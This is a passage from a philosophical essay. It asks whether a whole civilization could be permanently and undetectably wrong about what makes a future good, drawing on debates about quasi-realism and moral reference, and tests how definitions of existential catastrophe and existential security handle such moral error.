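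Error theorists agree with the traveler that B is false. They think that moral claims presuppose an authority that binds people whatever they want, and that nothing has such authority. The settlers' error could last forever if nobody ever convinced them of error theory. But A is false for the same reason, and so is the claim that any other future would have been better, so the settlers have lost nothing by their false belief.

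The table compares these theories with Carlsmith's externalist realism.

| Theory | What would make B true | Can the settlers be wrong about B? |
|---|---|---|
| Simple subjectivism | The speaker approves of it | Only by misjudging their own feelings |
| Idealized subjectivism | The speaker would approve after ideal reflection | Only if ideal reflection goes beyond any they would accept |
| Ideal-observer theory | Ideal observers would approve | Yes, if the observers are not idealized settlers, but the observers could tell |
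| Constructivism | It follows from an agent's standpoint | Humean: no. Kantian: yes, but they could reason their way out |
| Superassertibility | Some warrant for it would survive all inquiry | Only if some further inquiry would undermine B |
| Error theory | Nothing could | Yes, but A is false too |
| Externalist realism | Facts independent of everyone's attitudes | Yes, and perhaps nobody could ever tell |

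Only in the last row could the settlers lose most of the possible value through an error that no possible agent could recognize. (Internalist realism could allow this too, because it implies only that anyone who fully understood the moral truth would care about it, not that anyone could find it.)

### Egan's argument about quasi-realism

The table leaves out expressivism because expressivists don't start by asking what makes moral claims true. *Truth in Ethics* (Wright 1995) presents their view as holding that moral language expresses attitudes rather than depicting facts, and that realists and error theorists therefore both misunderstand its purpose. Early expressivists such as A. J. Ayer concluded that "stealing is wrong" is neither true nor false, which would mean that the settlers can't be wrong about morality.

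Simon Blackburn thinks expressivists are entitled to say what realists say, and his "quasi-realism" is the project of showing this. On his view, saying it is true that stealing is wrong just repeats one's disapproval of stealing. Saying that stealing would be wrong whatever anyone thought expresses disapproval of it in all circumstances, including those in which everyone likes it. A quasi-realist who prefers varied lives can therefore sincerely say, as a realist would, that A is true and would still be true if the whole universe believed B.

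It is harder for her to say, "I think B is wrong, but I may be mistaken." Disapproval isn't meant to match the world, so it can't be mistaken in the way a belief that the cat is on the mat can. Blackburn's solution is that we admire certain qualities in a thinker, such as information, imagination and coherence, and know that people who lack them form bad opinions. It would be "unpardonably smug" to assume that we have them all. On this view, to worry that I am mistaken is to worry that I would change my mind if I improved in these ways.

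This works well for ordinary doubts. Egan, in *Quasi-realism and fundamental moral error* (2007), argues that it fails for what he calls fundamental error, which is the same thing as stable moral error. His argument runs as follows:

1. A moral belief of mine is stable if it would survive every change that I would regard as an improvement.
2. On Blackburn's account, a moral belief of mine is mistaken only if some improvement would lead me to abandon it.
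3. So no moral belief of mine can be both stable and mistaken.
4. Other people's moral beliefs can be both.
5. So I know, before looking at any evidence, that I am immune to a kind of error to which other people are not.

*Error and the Limits of Quasi-Realism* (Bex-Priestley 2018) uses an example from Allan Gibbard that supports step 4. An ideally coherent Caligula wants only to maximize suffering, and no change he would welcome would alter this. His belief that he ought to torture people is stable but surely false. But step 5 conflicts with a principle Egan calls "No Smugness": there is no kind of moral error that others can make but that I am guaranteed in advance not to make. Egan thinks this principle is part of ordinary moral thought, so a quasi-realist who has to give it up has failed to preserve that thought.

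Bex-Priestley explains the asymmetry by picturing a great hall of hypothetical observers, with the better informed further north and the more sensitive further east. I admire an observer called Irene, who is well to the northeast of me. Irene may think that she could improve too and admire Jon, and so on until the path reaches Edna, who sees no way to improve. The path might instead go on forever or turn in a circle, in which case what matters is whether the observers on it eventually agree. To doubt one of my opinions is to suspect that Edna would reject it. Caligula's path ends somewhere else, and I can call the opinions at its end false because I judge them from my own path. I have no separate position from which to call Edna's opinions false, because my own path leads to her.

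Blackburn replied in 2009 that Egan had run together two claims:

- If nothing that I could *recognize* as an improvement would undermine a belief, it is true.
- If nothing that *is* an improvement would undermine a belief, it is true.

Blackburn accepts only the second, but Egan's argument needs the first. This seems to describe the settlers' predicament well. There may be a change, such as coming to love variety, that would improve their thinking but that every one of them would regard as brain damage.

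Sebastian Köhler objects that Blackburn has not explained what an expressivist would be thinking if she applied this to herself. For an expressivist, to call a change an improvement is to approve of it. So if I think my belief would survive every change I consider an improvement, but might not survive every actual improvement, I contradict myself. I am thinking that it would survive every change I approve of, but might not survive every change I approve of. I can think this about the settlers without contradiction, because they and I approve of different changes.

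Ridge, in *I Might Be Fundamentally Mistaken* (2015), tries to remove the contradiction by separating "would" from "could". I can believe that a pen would fall if I let go of it and still admit that it could fail to. Likewise, I can believe that my opinion is stable, meaning that it would survive every improvement, and still admit that it could fail to. Only someone completely certain that her opinion was stable would have to deny this, and Ridge thinks she would be smug whatever her theory of morality. Gamester, in *Fallibility without Facts* (2021), finds a flaw in this reply, which lets me say that my opinion is stable and that it could be mistaken, but not that it could be both stable and mistaken. In the same way, a pen that would fall could fail to fall, but it could not do both.

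Bex-Priestley thinks expressivists should concede the point. They can't consistently deny that, necessarily, if one of their own moral judgments is stable, it is true. Realists can deny this, so quasi-realists can't say everything that realists say. But Bex-Priestley thinks this limitation is minor. He can still doubt each of his moral opinions, since he doesn't know which are stable, and suppose that other people are better at moral inquiry. He only has to believe that he could correct any mistake he has made. He counts this as an advantage, because a realist who thinks she might be hopelessly cut off from the moral truth has to answer that worry, while an expressivist can't coherently have the worry at all.

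### Immunity for a whole civilization

A quasi-realist settler would have to say that other civilizations may be permanently wrong about what makes a future good, but that hers is not. Her guarantee against such error covers only her own stable beliefs, but all the settlers stably believe B, so each settler's guarantee also covers the others' belief in B. The traveler has her own guarantee and concludes from it that the entire civilization is wrong.

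A quasi-realist today who prefers varied lives can accept the whole story of the settled civilization, as long as it is about other people. She can also suspect that most of her contemporaries are stably wrong about something, if she disagrees with them about it. But she can't suppose that she belongs to such a civilization and stably shares its error, the possibility that disturbs non-convergent realists.

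A quasi-realist can still fear that humanity will one day turn into the settled civilization, and can try to prevent it. Bex-Priestley points out that his immunity does not extend even to his own future selves, whom he would have to inspect like anyone else. Once the quasi-realist's descendants had become settlers, they could no longer have this fear about themselves. For someone deciding now which values to pass on, fear about what humanity might become is probably more useful than fear about oneself.

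One might try to avoid the asymmetry by declining to judge the settlers at all. In *Gibbardian Humility* (2014), James Lenman imagines "the Others", clever beings in a remote galaxy whose moral beliefs strike us as alien and perhaps horrible. Lenman sees no point in declaring that they are wrong and we are right, because he thinks moral correctness is a matter for people trying to live together in a moral community. Gamester asks what we should say if the Others traveled to Earth. The settlers make this question pressing, because they want to fill every galaxy they can reach, and the traveler may have plans for some of those galaxies.

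Gamester's own solution treats fundamental disagreement as a sign that there may be no determinate answer. A person's moral outlook includes her views about what makes someone a good moral thinker. She could revise this outlook through a series of changes, each of which would look like an improvement to her when she made it. The outlooks she could reach this way *favor* a claim if, from each of them, she could still reach a point at which she would accept the claim for good. If a claim were correct whenever *my* reachable outlooks favored it, I would have Egan's immunity and nobody else would. Gamester therefore pools my reachable outlooks with those of everyone whom successful inquiry would lead me to consider reasonable. A claim is determinately correct if the pool favors it, determinately incorrect if the pool favors its negation, and otherwise indeterminate.

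Suppose the traveler's reachable outlooks favor A and the settlers' favor B. If successful inquiry would lead her to regard the settlers' outlook as reasonable, their outlooks go into the pool, and it is indeterminate whether A or B is true, so the settlers have made no determinate mistake. If successful inquiry would lead her to regard their outlook as unreasonable, perhaps because they can't imagine a long life, she leaves their outlooks out, and the settlers can be determinately wrong. Gamester thinks this exclusion is not smug, because it depends on the settlers' lack of imagination and not merely on their outlook being different from hers.

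But the settlers can apply the same test to her. If, by their standards, she is attached to variety only because of an unusual childhood, they will exclude her and conclude that B is determinately correct. Each side then has principled grounds for its verdict, and neither can use the theory to persuade the other. Gamester's proposal seems to remove the asymmetry between people who respect each other's judgment, where it was most embarrassing, but not between people who don't.

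Gamester also describes how an expressivist can make sense of her own stable error. She can say that if expressivism is false and some form of realism is true, her stable moral beliefs might be mistaken. An expressivist who is only 80% confident of her theory can therefore still worry about sharing the settlers' fate, but only within the 20% chance that the theory is false.

### What the settlers mean by "good"

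Some theories that their defenders call realist also leave little room for the settlers' error, because of what they imply about the meaning of moral words. Richard Boyd proposed that moral words refer to properties in the same way as scientific words do. On his causal theory, a word refers to a property if that property regulates its use, so that what people say with the word tends, over time, to become approximately true of the property. People could talk about water for thousands of years while being badly mistaken about it, because water caused both their use of the word and the gradual improvement in what they said with it.

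If something similar is true of "good", what the settlers' word refers to depends on which property has regulated their use of it. For a billion years they have applied it to brief, intensely happy lives, noticed when such lives went badly and adjusted their opinions. The best candidate is some property that these lives have, and B is roughly true of that property. The traveler's "good" refers to a different property, one that a life needs length and variety to have. So the settlers and the traveler are each right about the property they are talking about.

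The settlers' founders presumably inherited the word "good" from us, so if A is true in our language, they were wrong when they first adopted B. On this view, as their descendants went on applying the word to brief lives, its reference would gradually have shifted until B became true. Names do shift in this way. In an example from the philosopher Gareth Evans, "Madagascar" once named part of the African mainland, and Marco Polo misapplied it to the island. Anyone who calls the island Madagascar now is right. But it is hard to believe that the founders' descendants could have made their future good by continuing to misapply a word.

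In the early 1990s, Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons turned this kind of discomfort into an argument against Boyd. They began with Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the clear liquid in its rivers has a different chemical composition. Its inhabitants use "water" to refer to that liquid, so they don't contradict us when they say "water is not H₂O". Horgan and Timmons then imagined Moral Twin Earth, whose inhabitants use "good" and "right" much as we do, to evaluate actions and decide what to do. They supposed that the properties regulating our moral words fit some consequentialist theory, while the properties regulating theirs fit a non-consequentialist one, perhaps because they are more prone to guilt and less prone to sympathy than we are. On Boyd's theory, we and they are talking about different things. But if we met them and argued about whether to sacrifice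 one person to save five, it would seem that we really disagreed. Horgan and Timmons conclude that the causal theory is wrong about moral words.

The traveler and the settlers seem to disagree in the same way. If a dictionary translated the settlers' word "good" as "brief-and-blissful", both sides would probably feel that the translator had missed the point of their argument. This intuition supports the realist's claim that the settlers could be mistaken, but an expressivist would also expect it, since the two sides have conflicting attitudes about what to do with the galaxies.

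The causal theorist may be able to accommodate the intuition. Critics often object that reductive realism, which identifies moral properties with ordinary natural ones, makes both sides of a moral dispute right. In *Quasi-Realism for Realists*, Streumer (2025) argues that reductive realists can answer this objection by borrowing expressivists' moves, and that the remaining difference between the two views is then unimportant. The traveler could presumably say "B is false" to reject B, whatever property the settlers' word picks out. But if she borrows these moves, she may also inherit Egan's problem, because it would again be easier for her to make sense of the settlers' permanent error than of her own.

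Matti Eklund's *Choosing Normative Concepts* (2017) asks whether there could be alternative concepts, like Clarke-Doane's "ought*", that play the same part as ours in deciding what to do but apply to different things. If so, the settlers and the traveler may each be right in their own terms, but a realist would still want to know whether reality itself favors either way of living.

Eklund considers the possibility that a concept's role in guiding action determines what it refers to. If it does, two concepts with the same role must refer to the same property. The settlers and the traveler both use "good" to decide what kind of future to build, so they would be talking about the same thing, and at least one of them would be wrong. This would help the non-convergent realist by explaining how people can share a subject without ever coming to agree about it. She would still have to explain how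 a role in guiding action could single out one property, and why that property should be one that requires long and varied lives. People who use the word in that role all their lives might also have no way of discovering which property it refers to.

### Realism as agreement among ideal reasoners

Lukas Gloor, an anti-realist who has written a series of essays on metaethics, thinks the notion of an undiscoverable moral truth is too obscure to be worth defending. He would call himself a moral realist if all philosophically inclined reasoners, reflecting under ideal conditions with every resource they could want, found the question of what is ultimately valuable clear enough to answer and came to largely the same conclusions. He would then say that there was "One Compelling Axiology" (an axiology is a theory of what is valuable), but he doubts that this would happen.

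Gloor's definition makes convergence part of realism and makes the settled civilization impossible. If every ideal reasoner would end up accepting B, then B is the one compelling view, and nothing else could make it false. If some would end up accepting B and others A, there is no moral truth for the settlers to have missed.

Realists object that this confuses what reasoners would think with what is true, since even the best reasoners might all be wrong. Gloor is aware of the objection but can't make sense of a truth that every reasoner might miss, however good the conditions for reflection were. A realist can answer that "true" has its usual meaning here. A is true if and only if good lives need length and variety, and that condition isn't about reasoners. Someone who understands A already understands how everyone could be wrong to deny it. This answers the complaint that the idea makes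 no sense, but it doesn't explain what would make A true, which may be what really puzzles Gloor.

Gloor also mentions other difficulties for his test. Small changes in what we count as ideal conditions might change whether reasoners agree, and any agreement might only show that they happen to share the same subjective values. The forum post *Can We Naturalize Moral Epistemology?* builds on the second point by separating whether there is a real truth about morality from which values people would accept after encountering many arguments. It recommends setting the question of truth aside, because only the other question is open to evidence and affects what we do.

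The same post raises the possibility that several chains of argument could each convince everyone, but of different conclusions. Gloor's test does not clearly cover this case. A different set of lectures could then have led the settlers to a belief in A that was just as unanimous and stable. If reasoners must follow a particular chain to count as ideal, someone has to specify which one. Otherwise, everyone might converge, but on a view that depends on which chain they happened to follow. A realist would see this as another reason to define moral truth without mentioning agreement, while Gloor could say it shows there is no moral truth.

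People who find the settled civilization worrying would find it just as worrying if they adopted his definition. They could no longer describe what worries them as a mistake about moral truth, but they could still say that they care about long and varied lives, which the settlers passed up.

### Hidden error without realism

MacAskill's definition of moral error also applies if idealized subjectivism is true, which lets them make a stronger claim. The settled civilization can then be a success by the settlers' reflective standard and a disaster by yours. The settlers would not recognize the disaster, because their own reflection supports B. You could recognize it in principle, but you will have died long before then, probably without finishing your reflection. So even if there are no independent moral facts, a whole civilization can fail by someone's standard without anyone alive at the time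 being able to tell.

You could also bring this about yourself. Suppose you now favor B, help found a civilization devoted to it and die content, although another century of thought would have converted you to A. You would have been wrong by your own standard. This kind of mistake may be easier to avoid than the kind that is possible if realism is true. One reader of MacAskill's essay guessed that a hundred years of reflection would be 90% likely to prevent massive moral errors if anti-realism is true, but perhaps only 40% likely if realism is true. The reader's reason was that, under anti-realism, the reflection would take you most of the way to your own final view. The numbers are only illustrations, but the reason for the difference seems sound.

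However, reflecting for a century helps only if the people who run the future end up with the views you would. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue in their Forethought essay that if anti-realism is true, they probably won't, because ethics has too many "free parameters". Two people who both become classical utilitarians still need to agree about what pleasure is, which brains or other physical structures produce it most efficiently, and which experiences are best, including kinds that nobody has yet had. According to anti-realists, nothing about the experiences settles how valuable they are. Shared human preferences may lead both people to prefer joy to toothache, but are unlikely to lead them to choose the same joys from the vast range of possible ones. People who are not utilitarians also have to decide what else matters, how to trade it off against welfare, and exactly how fast the value of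 each good diminishes as there is more of it.

Suppose there are ten such questions, and the future's decision-makers have an 80% chance of reaching the answer you would have reached on each. If the questions are independent, they have a 0.8^10, or about 11%, chance of agreeing with you on all ten. The expected loss depends on how much value each disagreement destroys. If each one halves the value of the future by your standard, the future's expected value is 0.9^10, or about 35%, of what was possible. If each one destroys nearly all of it, the expected value is little more than 11%.

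MacAskill and Moorhouse think that only a narrow range of futures comes close to the best, so they would presumably choose a figure near the lower end. But the answers are probably correlated, since people who agree about what pleasure is are more likely to agree about which experiences are best. This raises the chance of complete agreement.

Free parameters do not always produce error. If your own preferred way of reflecting could lead you to A or to B, depending on which book you happened to read first, there may be no fact about which you would value after ideal reflection. A future built on B would then be neither a mistake nor a success by your standard, because your standard would not be definite enough to decide between A and B.

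A false belief in moral realism could also cause a hidden loss. MacAskill describes a civilization whose leaders wrongly think there is a moral truth everyone will eventually discover. They see little danger in letting others take power, because they expect the newcomers to reach the same conclusions. The newcomers reach different ones and are perfectly happy with them, and most of what the old leaders would have valued never comes to exist. The opposite mistake is dangerous too, because people who wrongly think there is no moral truth may see less reason to examine their preferences or take strange moral ideas seriously.

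All of this assumes that people can at least know their own attitudes. Suikkanen denies that they always can and uses this to explain how there could be unknowable moral facts without realism. As Darryl's distraction gets longer, your approval of it weakens and eventually turns into disapproval. At some point you still approve, but so faintly that you can't know that you do. On simple subjectivism, looking away for that long is permissible because you approve of it, and since you can't know that you approve, you can't know that it is permissible. On relativism, the same applies to the attitudes of a community. An expressivist can say that you can't tell exactly where your approval would end if your attitudes were as good as they could be. The exceptions are response-dependence theorists who idealize people so slightly that we can always find out how they would judge. They have to reject or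 weaken Suikkanen's safety condition on knowledge.

These hidden facts are as small as the ones in Darryl's original case. Nobody's enthusiasm for brief lives would be so faint that they mistook it for enthusiasm for long ones. But if moral truth depends on the attitudes we *would* have, we can make much larger mistakes about those. At twenty, people are often sure that they will never want children or never leave their religion, and they are often wrong. A civilization might be just as wrong about what it would value after a million years of thought. If it stopped thinking after a thousand years and made its values impossible to change, it could fail by its own standard and never find out. The settlers' case is different because they did the thinking and it led them to B.

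## Whether definitions of existential catastrophe and security count such error

If A is true, committing to B lost the settlers most of what humanity could have achieved, and they will never find out. Whether this was an existential catastrophe depends on the definition. Philosophers have defined the term by how much value is actually lost because of an event, how much loss anyone should have expected from it, and which futures it closes off. Greaves (2023) compares these definitions in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*.

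The narrowest definition Greaves considers is the premature extinction of intelligent, sentient life that originated on Earth. The settlers may no longer be human, but they are intelligent and sentient, so by this definition no existential catastrophe has occurred. Greaves thinks the definition leaves out too much, because a permanent worldwide dictatorship could be about as bad as extinction. Her other definitions use extinction as a benchmark. Roughly, they count any event that is nearly as bad as humanity's early extinction, or worse.

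### Actual and expected losses

On the ex post version of this idea, an existential catastrophe is an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. That value is how much value the world would lose if humanity went extinct immediately and painlessly. Greaves leaves "large" vague but suggests 90% or 50% as a reasonable threshold.

On this definition, nobody can be certain in advance which events would be catastrophes, since even a dictatorship that looks permanent might collapse. Trivial acts can also turn out to be catastrophes. Helping a stranger across the road slightly changes who meets whom and therefore who is born, possibly including a future dictator. Similarly, a librarian might have caused an existential catastrophe by recommending the wrong book on population ethics to one of the settlers' founders. Greaves finds these results "arguably a little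 strange" but not clearly mistaken, because they don't imply that anyone should have spent resources on preventing the act. We could avoid these results by requiring the loss to be part of the event itself, as the deaths in a tsunami are part of the tsunami. But then a permanent dictatorship would not count as a catastrophe either, because most of the harm comes long after the takeover.

In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) prefer to define existential catastrophe ex ante, as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of *expected* value. Their example is a regime that humanity has only a slight chance of escaping. If catastrophes have to be permanent, entering the regime doesn't count as one when humanity happens to escape, even though everyone had excellent reasons to avoid it. On their definition, entering the regime is a catastrophe whether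 or not humanity escapes, and losing the last hope of escape would be another.

To define what it means for an event to cause a loss of expected value, Greaves suggests starting with the probabilities that the evidence supports and working out how they shift if we suppose that the event happens. The definition can't rely on a fall in people's estimates after the event, because extinction would leave nobody to make any. There are two ways to work out the shift, conditioning and imaging, and they give different results in a case she calls Secret lock-in.

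In Secret lock-in, a totalitarian dictatorship takes over the world and makes life grim for almost everyone. A resistance forms, and people reasonably hope to overthrow the regime within their lifetimes. But powerful AI technology has made the regime permanent, and only its inner core knows this. Let D be the event that everyone else finds compelling evidence that the regime is permanent. Intuitively, the takeover was the catastrophe, and people would only learn from D that it had happened.

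Suppose that people under the regime think it has a 10% chance of being permanent, and that their future is worth 2 if it is and 70 if it isn't. The expected value is then 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 70 = 63.2.

- *Conditioning* on D means asking what to expect on learning that D has happened. People would become almost certain that the regime was permanent, so the expected value would drop to about 2. This is a loss of about 97%, which makes D an existential catastrophe.
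- *Imaging* on D means asking how things would be if D were to happen. Finding evidence of permanence doesn't make a regime permanent. The 90% probability that the regime is temporary therefore moves to possible worlds in which it is still temporary and people have found misleading evidence. As long as the resistance doesn't give up, the expected value stays at 63.2, and D is not a catastrophe.

Greaves thinks calling D a catastrophe would be tolerable, but she prefers imaging because it separates causing a disaster from learning about one. Decision theorists draw the same distinction in Newcomb's problem, where taking only one of two boxes is evidence that the box contains a fortune but doesn't put the fortune there. On the definition she prefers, an event counts as an existential catastrophe if it permanently destroys a large fraction of humanity's expected value. The probabilities are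 those the evidence supports, and imaging determines how much value an event destroys.

### When the hidden fact is moral

People in Secret lock-in don't know which possible world they live in, whereas the settlers may know this and still be wrong about how good their world is. Greaves's definitions don't account for the settlers' kind of ignorance, because she treats the value function, which assigns a value to each possible world, as fixed. An event can then change expected value only by changing how probable the worlds are.

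If the fixed function is the true one, and A is true, then settling on B is an existential catastrophe even on her ex ante definition. The founders knew what they were going to build, and by the true standard it was worth very little. This result is odd for a definition based on evidence, because it depends on a fact for which nobody may ever have any evidence. To avoid it, we have to add doubt about the value function itself. The simplest way is to average over moral views as well as over possible worlds:

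expected value = P(B) × value if B is true + P(A) × value if A is true.

The following numbers are only illustrative. Extinction is worth 0 whichever view is true. Keeping the future open, without committing to either view, is worth 70 whichever is true. Settling on B is worth 100 if B is true and 5 if A is true. If the founders have 60% credence in B, the expected value of settling is

0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 5 = 62.

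Settling therefore lowers expected value by 8, from 70 to 62. This loss is far less than half of 70, so settling is not a catastrophe ex ante. But if A is true, settling actually loses 65 out of 70, or 93%, which is a catastrophe ex post even at the 90% threshold. If B is true, settling gains 30.

The founders would have to doubt B quite seriously before settling on it became an ex ante catastrophe. With a threshold of one half, their credence in B would have to be below about 32%, and with a threshold of 90%, below about 2%. The verdict also depends on whose credences we use:

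| | Credence in B | Expected value of settling | Change from 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settlers | 99% | about 99 | gain of 41% |
| Founders | 60% | 62 | loss of 11% |
| Traveler | 10% | 14.5 | loss of 79% |

Greaves accepts that the same event can count as an existential catastrophe for one evaluator at one time and not for another. This is harmless when evaluators differ because one has seen more evidence, since they can share it. But the settlers and the traveler may have the same evidence and still disagree about whether the biggest event in history was a triumph or a disaster.

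Imaging doesn't help either. Suppose a seemingly flawless argument for A turns up after the galaxies are full, when it is too late to rebuild them, and would raise a reasonable person's credence in A from 40% to 95%. Conditioning on the argument's arrival lowers expected value from 62 to 9.75, so the arrival is an existential catastrophe. With imaging, it isn't one, because no argument can make a moral view true. The same is true in Secret lock-in, but there an earlier event, the takeover, can be called the catastrophe instead. Here the earlier event is settling on B, which lowers expected value by only 8, so with imaging there is no catastrophe at any time under the ex ante definition.

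A defender of the ex ante definition could answer that we have described the earlier event in too little detail. "A dictatorship takes over" may not be an ex ante catastrophe either, if most dictatorships soon fall. Greaves counts a takeover as a catastrophe when the dictatorship is in fact permanent. The matching description of the settlers' choice is "humanity settles permanently on a badly mistaken view". When we image on that description, we suppose that humanity settles on B if A is true, and on some other view, which we can also value at 5, if B is true. The expected value is then 5 whatever the founders' credences are, and the loss is 93%.

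This seems to be a good reply, but it means that the same decision is a catastrophe under one description and not under another. It also makes the ex ante definition behave like the ex post one, because the founders could not know that the second description applied to them, just as they could not know that A was true. They could only say there was a 40% chance of it.

Objective chances give a similar result. Greaves considers defining existential catastrophe by the chances that appear in our ordinary large-scale theories of the world, such as the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis, which President Kennedy put "somewhere between one out of three and even". Cotton-Barratt and Ord also have objective probabilities in mind. In Secret lock-in, the chance of recovery collapses at the takeover whether or not anyone knows it. But basic moral truths are presumably not a matter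 of chance. If A is true, its chance was always 1, and settling on B was a drop from 70 to 5. The 60% makes sense only as a description of a thinker's uncertainty, like someone's credence that a particular fifty-digit number is prime.

The ex ante calculation also needs a common scale for A and B, which the example gets by assuming that both views value extinction at 0 and the open future at 70. This is one of several methods that Forethought lists for comparing value across moral theories, noting that philosophers disagree about which is correct and even about whether such comparisons mean anything. Another method gives the best possible future the same value on every view. Suppose the best future is worth 200 on A and 100 on B. To make them equal, we halve all of A's numbers, so that if A is true, the open future is worth 35 and the settled one 2.5. The expected value of keeping the future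 open is now 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 35 = 56, and that of settling is 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 2.5 = 61. The new scale turns settling from a small expected loss into a small expected gain, although neither theory has changed.

The ex post loss is still 93%, because 32.5 out of 35 is the same fraction as 65 out of 70. Calculating it means comparing two futures by the standard of a single view, so it needs no exchange rate between views. For moral error, the ex ante definition requires a controversial comparison that the ex post definition doesn't, which is a problem for philosophers who prefer ex ante definitions because they are easier to apply.

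### Lost potential

Most writers on existential risk define it by lost potential instead. In 2013 Nick Bostrom, who introduced the concept, described an existential risk as one that threatens premature extinction or "the permanent and drastic destruction" of intelligent life's "potential for desirable future development". Ord's definition refers simply to the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* quotes Ord's explanation that a catastrophe can be existential even if some potential survives, as long as "the greater part of our potential is gone and very little remains".

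Ord understands potential in terms of all the futures still open to humanity, including ones that need technology nobody has invented yet, but deliberately doesn't specify how these futures determine humanity's potential. Greaves considers three ways to specify this. Potential might be the value of the best future still possible, the expected value of the future, or its expected value if humanity follows the best available course of action.

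If potential is the value of the best future still possible, the settlers have kept nearly all of it, because they could still rebuild their galaxies. The same is true if potential is what they would achieve by acting as well as possible, because if A is true, that means rebuilding. So on either definition they have suffered no existential catastrophe, however long they go on wasting their galaxies.

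Greaves rejects both readings for reasons that apply to the settlers too. She tests the best-possible-future reading with a dictatorship that has a 1% chance of falling. Such a takeover is surely an existential catastrophe, even though the best possible future is still possible. She objects to the best-course-of-action reading because a lasting dictatorship is terrible only because we don't expect humanity to follow the best course. We don't expect the settlers to follow it either. Greaves concludes that potential, properly understood, is just expected value, which leads back to the question of whose moral credences to use.

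Convergence Analysis, a group that studies existential risk, distinguishes an existential catastrophe from a scenario in which humanity keeps its potential but never uses it well. The settlers seem to start in the second category, but they lose potential over time because stars burn out and energy spent on brief minds can't be used for anything else. If they use up 1% of their remaining resources every million years, half of what they could have done is out of reach after about 69 million years, and 90% after about 229 million. At some point their potential has been destroyed rather than left unused, though this didn't happen on any particular day. Convergence Analysis allows for this, holding that an existential catastrophe can be slow and go unnoticed. Such a gradual loss fits less well with definitions that require an event.

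### Dystopias that people want

Ord's category of desired dystopia, in which most inhabitants want things as they are, seems to fit the settlers. It is one of three kinds of dystopia with no way out, which he distinguishes by how many of their inhabitants want them. In an enforced dystopia, such as the one in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, only some do. The EA Forum's entry on dystopia illustrates the kind that nobody wants with a society in which everyone must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day and help kill anyone who refuses. They all hate the rule, but nobody dares to break it.

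Ord's examples of desired dystopias include "worlds that forever fail to recognise some key form of harm or injustice", worlds that lock in a single fundamentalist religion, and worlds in which we replace ourselves with something much less valuable, such as machines that can't feel, without realizing it. *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes* concludes that perhaps nobody who lives through such a catastrophe will recognize it as one.

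None of this shows that Ord had permanently hidden errors in mind. A world might never recognize an injustice that an afternoon of honest thought would have revealed, and the fundamentalists might give up their religion if they could bring themselves to question it. The case of the unfeeling machines depends on a fact about consciousness rather than a moral fact. In Bostrom's version, as described on the EA Forum, a brilliant, busy civilization contains nobody whose welfare matters, even though its members may insist that they are conscious. Someone who knew all the non-moral facts about that civilization would see at once what was missing, but someone who knew all the non-moral facts about the settlers might still side with them.

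But Ord's wording doesn't exclude such errors either. People who *cannot* recognize a harm also forever fail to recognize it, so a desired dystopia can contain an error of any grade, from merely unnoticed to absolutely unrecognizable. Even a world of settlers who know that A is true and don't care counts, since a desired dystopia requires only that people want the world they have.

The settled civilization may count as an existential catastrophe even though the settlers are blissfully happy. A stricter reader might say it isn't bad enough, because Ord writes that an unrecoverable dystopia is locked into "a terrible form, with little or no value". But Ord also accepts that falling far short of what was possible can be catastrophic without any suffering, and in the example the settlers' future has only 7% of the value of the open one if A is true. He compares this to parents choosing not to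 educate their child, which may already have ruined the child's prospects even if the child is cheerful.

Whether a world counts as having little value depends on the moral view used to judge it. The EA Forum's entry notes that on classical utilitarianism, a world in which everyone lived as well as the most privileged people in today's richest countries could be a dystopia, because a world optimized for positive experience would be so much better. *Venn diagrams* leaves open whether the relevant standard is a person's own values or the "correct" moral theory. If it is the settlers' own values, they don't live in a dystopia. Cotton-Barratt and Ord define "value" as whatever "we" care about and want in the world, so the settlers don't live in a dystopia on their definition either if "we" includes them.

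Some people think this dependence makes the whole category a mistake. Arepo (2022), in *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions*, objects that an "existential catastrophe" need not involve anyone's existence or any catastrophe that anyone alive recognizes. If humanity came to accept a population ethic on which there was no need for vast numbers of future people, and lived happily on Earth until the sun died, this would be an existential catastrophe by the usual definitions. Arepo favors the kind of ethics on which this would be a terrible loss, but thinks building that judgment into the terminology is needlessly biasing.

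The complaint is fair against anyone who uses the term as if its application were uncontroversial, but weaker against the definitions themselves. "The loss of most of the possible value" doesn't mention variety, happiness or population size, so the settlers and the traveler can both accept it and disagree about what it applies to. A definition without evaluative words would only change the disagreement to one about whether existential catastrophes matter. Greaves points out that anyone who writes such a definition has to use their own beliefs about which outcomes matter. If the traveler defined existential catastrophe as the permanent loss of varied lives, the settlers could agree that one had happened and still question whether it was bad.

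### Low risk after a catastrophe

Ord's notion of existential security concerns only the risk from now on, so it leaves out any catastrophe that has already happened. Suppose that the settlers have Ord's 90.46% chance of escaping war, disease and every other later danger. If there is also a 40% chance that settling on B was itself an existential catastrophe in the ex post sense, the chance that they avoid catastrophe altogether is

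0.60 × 0.9046 ≈ 0.54,

or about 54%. Even if they removed every later danger, it would rise only to 60%.

The two kinds of risk also threaten different amounts of value. If A is true, the settlers have already lost value worth 65, and everything their safeguards protect is worth only 5.

The estimate also depends oddly on timing. Before the founders settled, the 40% chance of choosing wrongly was still a future risk, so their chance of avoiding catastrophe was about 54%. The day after, the choice was in the past, and the forward-looking estimate rose to about 90%. Taking the gamble had made them much more "secure", whether or not they had chosen correctly.

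The same problem affects Ord's plan to reach security first and work out what to do with the future afterwards. If the risk of ending the Long Reflection with a badly mistaken view is 40%, and this counts as an existential risk, then humanity has not yet reached security when it is about to begin reflecting. To say that it has, Ord would have to expect the reflection to succeed or leave moral error out of the calculation.

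### Four definitions of security

Someone who wants to say whether the settlers are secure could mean at least four things:

- *Truth-based security*: later risks are low, and the civilization has not in fact already lost most of the possible value.
- *Credence-based security*: by the civilization's own present credences, the total probability of catastrophe, past or future, is low.
- *Reflection-based security*: later risks are low, and no better reflection would reveal that the civilization has already lost most of the possible value.
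- *A two-part report*: one figure gives the risk of later catastrophes, and a separate one gives the probability that the civilization's moral view has already cost it most of the possible value.

If A is true, the settlers don't have truth-based security. An obvious objection is that truth-based security seems useless as a condition, because the settlers could never tell whether they had it. Everything they can observe about themselves would be the same either way.

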